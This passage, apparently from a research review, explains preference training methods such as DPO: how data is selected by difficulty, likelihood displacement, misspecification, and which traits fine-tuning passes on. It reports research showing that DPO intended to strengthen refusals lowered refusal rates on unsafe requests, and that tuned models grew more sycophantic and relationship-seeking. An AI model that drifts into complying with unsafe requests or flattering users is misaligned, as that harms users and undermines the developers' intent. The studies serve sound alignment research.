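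The paper's examples from the Argilla data make the capacity explanation look incomplete. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is baby talk full of giggles. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks for a choice between "yes", "no" and "impossible to say" on a question about World Cup tickets. The chosen answer gushes about the trip without picking an option, and the rejected answer is "Yes." Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled". A model that has learned from many other pairs to avoid gushing will get this one wrong, and there is no reason to expect a larger model to do better.

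By contrast, the pairs around the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to decline, seem to be labeled correctly. Their tasks include adding a 15-digit number and translating Japanese into Filipino, so limited ability is a natural explanation. Three examples per level is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a single ranking by validation loss mixes pairs the model can't handle with pairs it is right to reject.

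A larger model might reach its peak later because it understands harder pairs, or because it can memorize some wrong labels without changing its other answers. The experiment with three model sizes can't distinguish between these explanations.

Size may also be the wrong measure of capacity. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a model writes five answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten of the model's own answers. For a version of Tülu 3 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, training on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with an average of 29.5% for equally large random samples of the other prompts. Adding the hardest quarter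 to the rest made the final model slightly worse.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same comparison gave 34.3% and 34.8%, almost no difference. Both models have the same parameter count and pretrained base, so the difference between their results must come from later training. More instruction tuning may let a model handle prompts that were too hard for it at an earlier stage.

Difficulty therefore depends on the model, and capacity probably explains part of the problem, though how much is unclear. A more direct test would be to have several annotators relabel the hard pairs, then train models of different sizes only on the pairs whose labels the annotators confirmed.

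### Which preferences the first updates favour

When several preferences compete in the same training run, a model may learn some faster because of how it represents them internally. Im and Li studied this in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), using Anthropic's persona dataset. For each trait, such as agreeableness or risk seeking, the dataset has 500 statements that fit the trait and 500 that don't. The model is asked whether it would say each statement, and the chosen answer is "Yes" for statements that fit and "No" for the others.

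The two answers are the same words for every trait, so traits differ in how far apart the two groups of statements are inside the model. Im and Li represent each statement by the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to compute next-token probabilities. They call a trait more *distinguishable* when the average hidden state for its positive statements is further from the average for its negative ones.

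For trait $i$, let $b_i$ be the positive average minus the negative average. Every pair starts with the same weight, so with equal numbers of examples per trait the first DPO update follows the plain average of these differences,

$$\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of traits. The improvement on trait $i$ is proportional to the dot product $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Im and Li scale this to define a *priority level*,

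$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b \rVert\,\lVert b_* \rVert},$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$. A trait gets high priority if its two groups of statements are far apart and if the direction between them agrees with the average direction for all the traits.

A made-up example with two traits and two internal dimensions shows both effects. The first trait has the vector $b_1 = (4, 0)$. The second trait's vector always has length 1, but its direction varies.

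| $b_2$ | $\bar b \cdot b_1$ | $\bar b \cdot b_2$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), perpendicular to $b_1$ | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly agrees | 9.2 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), partly opposes | 6.8 | −0.7 | 0.97 | −0.10 |

In the first row, four times the distance brings 16 times the improvement, because a longer $b_i$ contributes more to the average update and also makes the same update move that trait's answers further. In the last row, the first update makes the second trait worse. Later updates can repair this, since DPO puts more weight on pairs that have moved in the wrong direction, but they first have to undo the damage.

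The formula describes only the first update, and only when just the model's output layer is trained. Im and Li therefore checked whether the pattern holds in ordinary training by fine-tuning all of Llama-2-7B's parameters for one epoch on each of five traits. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable trait, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism".

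They then trained on two traits at once. The loss on the higher-priority trait fell much faster than the loss on the other when their priority levels were far apart, and at almost the same rate when the levels were close. Experiments with Mistral-7B gave similar results.

A preference that is learned more slowly may still be learned eventually, but developers often train for only an epoch or two, so training may stop first. The formula doesn't account for how much people care about a trait, so an important preference can easily have low priority. The test is much simpler than most preference data, where the answers are long and differ in many ways at once.

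An experiment suggests that a well-learned preference is also easy to reverse. DPO moved the model's internal representations of positive and negative statements further apart. When Im and Li then trained on flipped labels, the tuned model's loss fell faster than the original model's. They found the same with HH-RLHF, where the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers returned to near its original level within 100 steps of reversed training.

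### Evidence for keeping hard pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends almost the opposite of Selective DPO. It keeps the 10% of pairs in which the preferred response has the smallest lead in implicit reward. Validation loss rises as that lead shrinks, so this method keeps the kind of high-loss pairs that Selective DPO discards.

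The main difference is in the model that does the scoring. Gao and colleagues train their scoring models from the target model, on half of the same data. Qi and colleagues use a separate Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training. They then trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO on selections from four datasets, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
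|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

A random tenth of the data does nearly as well as all of it, or better, so most of the reduction in data doesn't depend on difficulty. Choosing the hardest tenth instead adds about 1 point, which is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, though the gain appears in all four datasets.

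Qi and colleagues justify their rule by noting that DPO gives more weight to pairs with a smaller lead. That is true of the scoring model, but the target model's training starts by weighting all pairs equally.

Their ranking also puts negative leads first, the pairs where the scoring model disagrees with the label. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, as reward models often do, the whole selection consists of such pairs. Training on them would probably go badly if most of their labels were wrong, so the result is modest evidence that many hard labels are right. Qi and colleagues also report beating Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, but the comparison is hard to interpret because they describe that method as using the uncertainty of a reward model, which it doesn't do.

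Another option is to keep the hard pairs but use a different loss for them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a hard pair as one whose answers received nearly equal ratings. They found that DPO did worse as the rating gap shrank. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then applies supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs.

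With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 16.6%, below DPO (20.4%) and Selective DPO (20.5%). The AlpacaEval gain depended on keeping the hard group small. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.5, which moved about half of the pairs into that group, the AlpacaEval score fell to 3.8%.

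In the 2024 survey of open models, supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers hardly changed how models ranked the two answers in a pair. MixDPO may therefore use the hard pairs to improve the model's writing without teaching it the preferences those pairs express.

Image-and-text models show a similar divide between easy and hard pairs. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs in which the rejected answer misdescribes an image. They held out a tenth of a 180,000-pair dataset and divided those pairs into four levels of difficulty. The hardest pairs had lower rewards than the easiest throughout training, by each of three measures of difficulty.

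Their remedy keeps every pair but multiplies beta by a factor between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest. A larger beta makes the loss on an easy pair level off sooner, so the hard pairs have more influence later in training. But with their base beta of 0.2, an easy pair at the maximum factor has more influence than a hard pair at the minimum until the gap in log-probability has grown by about 4.4 for both pairs.

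Qiu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and better general performance than with ordinary DPO. The difference in reward between easy and hard pairs also narrowed. This was at least partly because rewards on the easy pairs grew more slowly, so the narrowing doesn't establish that the model learned the hard preferences any better.

### The cost of dropping hard pairs

Selective DPO drops pairs with high validation loss, which express preferences that the model doesn't learn from the rest of the data. This removes the examples most likely to teach those preferences, and so almost guarantees that the model won't learn them. The model could mostly have learned the preferences in the remaining, easy pairs from other pairs anyway.

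Removing these pairs does no harm when their labels are wrong, but removing correctly labeled pairs makes the model worse at less common requests. The average score can still rise, because the remaining pairs teach common preferences more effectively and a general chat benchmark mostly tests those.

Gao and colleagues found such a loss in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's result partly to dropping hard pairs, many of which involved mathematics, and partly to the tuned model often giving the right answer in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. The drop in score therefore overstates the loss of mathematical ability.

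Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs, instead of 50%, brought Mistral's GSM8K score back to 28.6%. It also raised the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 58.4% to 62.1%, above DPO's 60.5%. The best cutoff depends on what developers test. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing it with an evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2, but developers who choose it using only chat prompts could miss a loss like the one in mathematics.

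Developers who drop preference pairs from training can check whether the model failed to learn those preferences by measuring reward accuracy separately on the dropped pairs. Selective DPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO across all test pairs, but that average could rise even if accuracy fell on the hardest pairs.

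## How can training on a preference make the model worse at it?

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards, even though the DPO loss had fallen as intended.

One explanation is *likelihood displacement*, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen answers and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pairs. DPO can also reverse a preference when the model can't represent the rewards behind the labels and the data contain far more comparisons of some answers than of others.

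### How both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed. If both probabilities fall to a tenth of their old values, the loss stays the same. If the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor than the chosen answer's, the loss decreases. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so other answers gain whatever these two lose, and the loss doesn't depend on which other answers gain.

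In a made-up example, a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement and has three possible answers. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected answer is "Never". The table shows two possible results of training with a beta of 0.1.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| After, if each score moves independently | 78% | 14% | 8% | 0.644 |
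| After, if the scores are linked | 41% | 8% | 51% | 0.644 |

Both results have the same loss because "No" is 5.4 times as probable as "Never" in each. The preference would also count as learned in both under ranking accuracy and reward accuracy, but in the last row the model's most likely answer is "Yes".

The last row is possible because a language model doesn't store a separate score for each answer. It computes a hidden state, and each token's score is the dot product of that hidden state with the token's own vector, called its *unembedding*. Suppose these vectors have two dimensions, with "No" at (−2, 0), "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference of their vectors, which is (1, −1). For each unit of movement, the scores change as follows:

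- "No" changes by (−2)(1) + (0)(−1) = −2.
- "Never" changes by (−3)(1) + (1)(−1) = −4.
- "Yes" changes by (2)(1) + (0)(−1) = +2.

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. The last row of the table shows the result of moving half a unit. Moving another half unit would cut "No" to 10%, raise "Yes" to 90%, and lower the loss again, to 0.598.

"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the negative meaning they share. The difference happens to point towards "Yes".

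### The single-token experiment

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They used statements from the persona dataset described earlier and gave each prompt a chosen and a rejected answer, each one token long. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

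| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, answers with many tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. This experiment used one training example and one token per answer, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning. Displacement therefore doesn't require any of those conditions, though some may make it worse.

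### Harmless and harmful displacement

The largest drop in the table, from training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", is harmless. The probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes", so a user would see much the same answer. Displacement is harmful when the answers that gain probability are clearly worse than the chosen one, for example when the chosen answer is "No" and the probability moves to "Yes".

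When answers are long, a fall in the chosen answer's probability is by itself weak evidence that the model has become worse. The model was already very unlikely to write that exact text, and many other texts may be just as good. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

A drop in a preferred answer's probability can also correct an overestimate. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the model, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. If people prefer an answer 60% of the time but the model implies 70%, the next step should make that answer less probable.

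### Measuring the similarity of two answers

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden states along the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the sum along the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. A higher score means the answers are more similar inside the model and predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Applying the same arithmetic to the token vectors for "No" and "Never" gives 6 − 4 = 2, which is exactly how much the score of "No" fell per unit of movement.

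The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score on real models. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. The probability of the chosen answers fell more for groups with higher scores, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

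The score depends on length. Hidden states within a model tend to point in similar directions, so a longer rejected answer usually increases the first term and therefore the score. Razin and colleagues normalize for length when they use the score to filter data.

### Why training on refusals reduced them

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

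The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. A model could learn from these pairs which refusal was better, but they included no example of compliance to avoid. As with "No" and "Never", widening the gap between two similar answers shifted probability towards the opposite kind of answer, in this case compliance. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell by more. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

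Filtering the pairs prevented the fall in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answers, while keeping all the pairs, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

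The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A simpler rule that keeps only pairs with one of each might therefore provide much of the same benefit. The CHES score would be more useful for preferences such as clarity or tone, where developers can't easily sort the answers into two kinds.

### Tracking where the probability goes

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of chosen, rejected and unrelated answers during training. With Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by an average of 11.90, which reduces their probability by a factor of about 150,000. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35 and that of unrelated answers by 27.55, while that of the outputs that were already most likely rose by 5.85.

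Researchers call this concentration the *squeezing effect*. Once a rejected answer is very improbable, pushing it down further does little to teach the preference, but the update still changes scores throughout the model. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, reduces these late updates. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the loss by

$$g = \sigma\big(50(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The factor is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, but only 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05, so improbable rejected answers have much less influence.

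The table compares Gate-DPO with other changes to the loss. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term across all pairs, while Cal-DPO pulls implicit rewards towards a fixed target.

| Method | Growth in the gap | Change in chosen answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
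| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO stopped the probability of chosen answers from falling and nearly did the same for unrelated answers, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew only about 60% as much as under DPO. A smaller average gap doesn't necessarily mean the model learned fewer preferences, since the gap for many pairs may have been larger than it needed to be. Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on detecting improbable answers.

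Displacement also varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered chosen answers by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi report win rates of 52% to 69% for gated models over ungated ones, but these come from only 30 prompts, which gives a single comparison a margin of error of about ±18 points. There is therefore little evidence yet that the gate improves what the models write.

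Image-and-text models show a similar pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), the chosen answers' implicit reward rose briefly under DPO, then declined after about 1,000 steps. Under ACPO's method, which scales down the rejected term, the chosen reward rose by about 8.5 and stayed steady.

### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trace displacement to the derivation of DPO in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). The RLHF objective penalizes changes to the probability of every possible answer, but they prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes only to the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Training on the DPO loss therefore can't guarantee a penalty for changing the probabilities of other answers.

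Let $t$ be an answer's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty contributes $t \log t$ for each answer, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the answers in it, the optimum of the narrower objective gives every answer in the dataset at most about 37% of its reference probability.

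Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. In the resulting loss, an answer's implicit reward is

$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}.$$

This is the DPO reward with beta divided by $t$. If a chosen answer's probability halves, its effective beta doubles, which increases the penalty for further drops.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. Chosen answers still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

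GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from longer training, but its summaries were hardly better than those the model wrote before training on these preferences. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the loss discourages raising a chosen answer's probability beyond $e$ (about 2.7) times the reference probability. For a 60-token answer, that allows an average increase of less than 2% per token.

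### Scoring each answer separately

Another option is to stop training on the gap alone. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) built pairs from wrong answers that Qwen3-8B gave to mathematics problems. A stronger model corrected each answer with as few edits as possible, and the corrected version became the chosen answer. Later in DPO training on these nearly identical pairs, the implicit reward of rejected answers fell sharply, while that of chosen answers no longer grew steadily.

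By contrast, training only on the corrected answers raised the probability of the other answer in each pair too, because the two share most of their text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the corrections also made the model steadily worse at following instructions, while DPO did not.

Lin and Han therefore give each answer its own term in the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r^+) - \log\sigma(-r^-),$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. If both rewards fall, with $r^+$ at −1 and $r^-$ at −5, DPO treats the pair as a lead of 4 and its loss is only 0.02. The separate loss is 1.32, nearly all of it from the fall in the chosen answer.

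The main results use a variant that subtracts a running average of the rewards from both terms. This probably weakens the protection, because the average also falls when both rewards fall. Training on about 4,000 pairs with the full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 6.2%, but that gain comes from the corrected data as well as the loss function.

### When the model can't represent the rewards

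The second kind of failure doesn't depend on how training proceeds. It can occur even if training minimizes the DPO loss exactly on unlimited data with accurate labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO looks for the implicit rewards that best reproduce the true win rates, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons:

$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big).$$

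Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times answers $i$ and $j$ are compared in the data, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that $i$ wins, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the chance implied by rewards $r$. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two chances are. If the model can represent the true rewards, it can match every $p^*_{ij}$, and the counts don't matter. If it can't, statisticians call it *misspecified*, and it must compromise in favor of the pairs that are compared most often.

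The earlier three-answer case shows how this can reverse a preference. The true rewards of answers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is best. The model's probabilities for them are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is its only adjustable number and starts at 0. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse.

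With a beta of 1, each pair's initial push on $\theta$ is its number of comparisons, times the difference between the true win rate and 50%, times the effect of $\theta$ on the gap. The first pair gets double weight because $\theta$ affects both of its answers.

| Pair | True result | Push with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons | Push with 10 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 wins 73% | −2.3 | −4.6 |
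| 2 and 3 | 2 wins 88% | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 wins 73% | +11.6 | +2.3 |
| Total | | +7.3 | −6.1 |

The 50 comparisons between answers 1 and 3 are correctly labeled as wins for answer 1, but this model can raise answer 1 only by lowering answer 2. Training continues until the opposing pushes on the model balance.

| | $\theta$ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
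| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, unbalanced counts | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, balanced counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

When the counts are unbalanced, the best answer becomes the least likely. Unlike displacement, this failure shows up in reward accuracy, because the gap between answers 1 and 2 has moved in the wrong direction. More data in the same proportions wouldn't fix this.

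In this small model, equal counts always move $\theta$ in the right direction. Real datasets can't be balanced this completely, because every prompt has too many possible answers to compare them all.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward during training. The offsets help fit the labels but aren't part of the finished model. A penalty discourages offsets that would change the direction RLHF would move the model.

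In the three-answer case, the offsets can be 1.5, 1.5 and 0. They place answers 1 and 2 equally far above answer 3, which the model can't do by itself. The model then only needs to produce implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding the offsets to these gives 1, 2 and 0, which match every comparison exactly, so AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.50$ with either set of counts. The average reward rises to 1.20.

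AuxDPO orders only the first two answers correctly, although the paper says it keeps the correct ordering. It gives answer 3 a probability of 30% and answer 1 a probability of 19%, even though answer 1 has the higher reward. No value of $\theta$ could rank all three correctly, because answer 3 always ranks between the other two.

AuxDPO also improved results on real models. After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO.

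These gains don't establish that DPO had failed because of misspecification, because an offset can also absorb a mislabeled pair, which would keep the model from learning the wrong preference. The theory is also harder to apply at this scale. With billions of parameters and only a few pairs in each batch, the only offsets that fully satisfy the condition are almost always zero, so the implementation enforces it loosely and keeps the offsets from vanishing. The extra calculations also raised memory use on most GPUs from 29 GiB to about 82 GiB.

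### Which cures fix which failures?

| Cure | Failure it has been shown to reduce | Main cost or gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by CHES score | falling refusal rates | discarded at least 85% of pairs |
| Fine-tuning term on chosen answers | falling refusal rates | smaller gains than filtering |
| Gate-DPO | falling probability of chosen and unrelated answers | smaller gap; little evidence about writing |
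| SquaredPO | damage from repeated passes through the data | almost no gain over the starting model |
| AuxDPO | reversal caused by unbalanced comparisons | much more memory; unclear cause of benchmark gains |

Filtering has the most direct evidence of changing harmful behaviour, but it removes comparisons between similar answers, which may be the only pairs from which the model can learn a fine distinction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose a method called ComPO that keeps these pairs. It trains on clearly different pairs in the ordinary way. For similar pairs, it tries small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a change that makes both less probable doesn't count as an improvement. It then combines the results into an update.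 They report better length-controlled win rates than existing methods across several model families, and changes in probability consistent with less displacement.

Training on the model's own answers is not enough by itself. In the refusal experiment, the model wrote both answers in each pair, which contributed to the problem because a fairly safe model often writes two refusals. But Razin and colleagues collected those answers only once, before training. If developers keep sampling during training, the judge can mark compliant answers as rejected once the model starts producing them. This should push the displaced probability back, though their experiment didn't test it.

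Fixing displacement may also leave misspecification in place. DPO-Positive, another variant of DPO, penalizes falls in the chosen answer's probability. In the unbalanced three-answer case, it still favored answer 1 (37%) over the better answer 2 (30%), though by a smaller margin than DPO did. AuxDPO fixes that case, but its loss still depends on the gap between two answers, so it doesn't directly prevent both from losing probability.

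## Which traits and values does fine-tuning fail to pass on?

A developer who wants a more honest or less flattering model cares about a trait expressed across thousands of preference pairs. A model can get many of those pairs wrong and still learn the trait. To test for a trait, researchers compare what the data favour with how training changed the model's behaviour.

If labelers reliably chose the politer answer and the tuned model is no politer than before, politeness is an unlearned preference. If the model has become more flattering but the preference pairs didn't favor flattery, the flattery is a side effect. If the chosen and rejected answers are equally polite, the pairs contain no preference about politeness, so a model whose politeness doesn't change hasn't failed to learn one. Few studies measure both the pairs and the change in the model trained on them, so the comparison often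 has to combine results from different papers.

### Finding traits in preference data

SEAL's regression used 19 features that its researchers had picked in advance, so it could miss traits they had not listed. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its features from the data.

1. They turn both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that must rebuild its input from only a few active features at a time. It learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four are active in any one pair.
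2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then labels 300 other pairs using only that description. The researchers drop the feature if those labels don't correlate with its activity.
3. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice:

$$\Pr(\text{labeler picks A}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell),$$

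where $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a preference for long answers from passing as a preference for something else. They then convert $b_j$ into a change in win rate.

The table gives some of the results. The LMArena data are votes from a public site for comparing chatbots. PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment contains choices between answers that one model wrote to reflect different values.

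| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
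| Stanford (Reddit) | informal language or slang | +7 |

The LMArena and HH-RLHF rows show opposite preferences on refusals. A model trained on a mix of the two datasets could move towards neither preference, and checking it against either dataset alone would then show an unlearned preference.

The method also shows which preferences a model can't learn from a dataset. If the answers in every pair are equally secular, no amount of labeling will reveal whether people prefer secular answers. In PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models, paired answers tend to differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options.

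The list of traits is incomplete. The features predicted labels with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore miss roughly a third of the reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

These findings describe the labels, but a model trained on those labels may learn something else. For example, most of the Community Alignment labelers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably marked down the answers about sustainability because it had nothing to do with the prompts. A model trained on the same pairs could learn to stay on topic or to avoid mentioning the environment, and the only way to find out which is to test the model.

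Movva and colleagues ran one such test on a reward model. After training on LMArena, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, so it had evidently learned the voters' dislike of refusals. They then flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2% with no clear loss elsewhere, which is good evidence that those pairs had caused the behaviour. However, the test covers only one trait in a reward model, and a language model trained on the reward could still fail to learn that trait.

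### PRISM before and after training

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the measurement missing for PRISM. It used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the PRISM preferences. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a short code for each user. Two years after the original survey, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both fine-tuned versions, as well as the original model and a prompted version, without knowing which was which. GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers on four traits.

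| Trait | Fine-tuned minus other models (1–10 scale) | Effect of one point on people's ratings (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.2 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | none detected |

Here "relationship-seeking" means that a model presents itself as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Of the three traits that grew, the one people valued least grew the most, but specificity still accounts for the largest share of the benefit, at about 2.2 points (0.46 × 4.9), compared with 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking.

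People gave these ratings to the finished models, so the last column doesn't show what the training pairs favoured. The analysis by Movva and colleagues does, at least in part. PRISM's labelers disliked definitive opinions, and the tuned models became slightly less opinionated, which is consistent with successful learning. But among the general features the analysis compared across datasets, the strongest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informal, expressive language, so it seems odd that training on those labels would produce a model that acts more like a friend.

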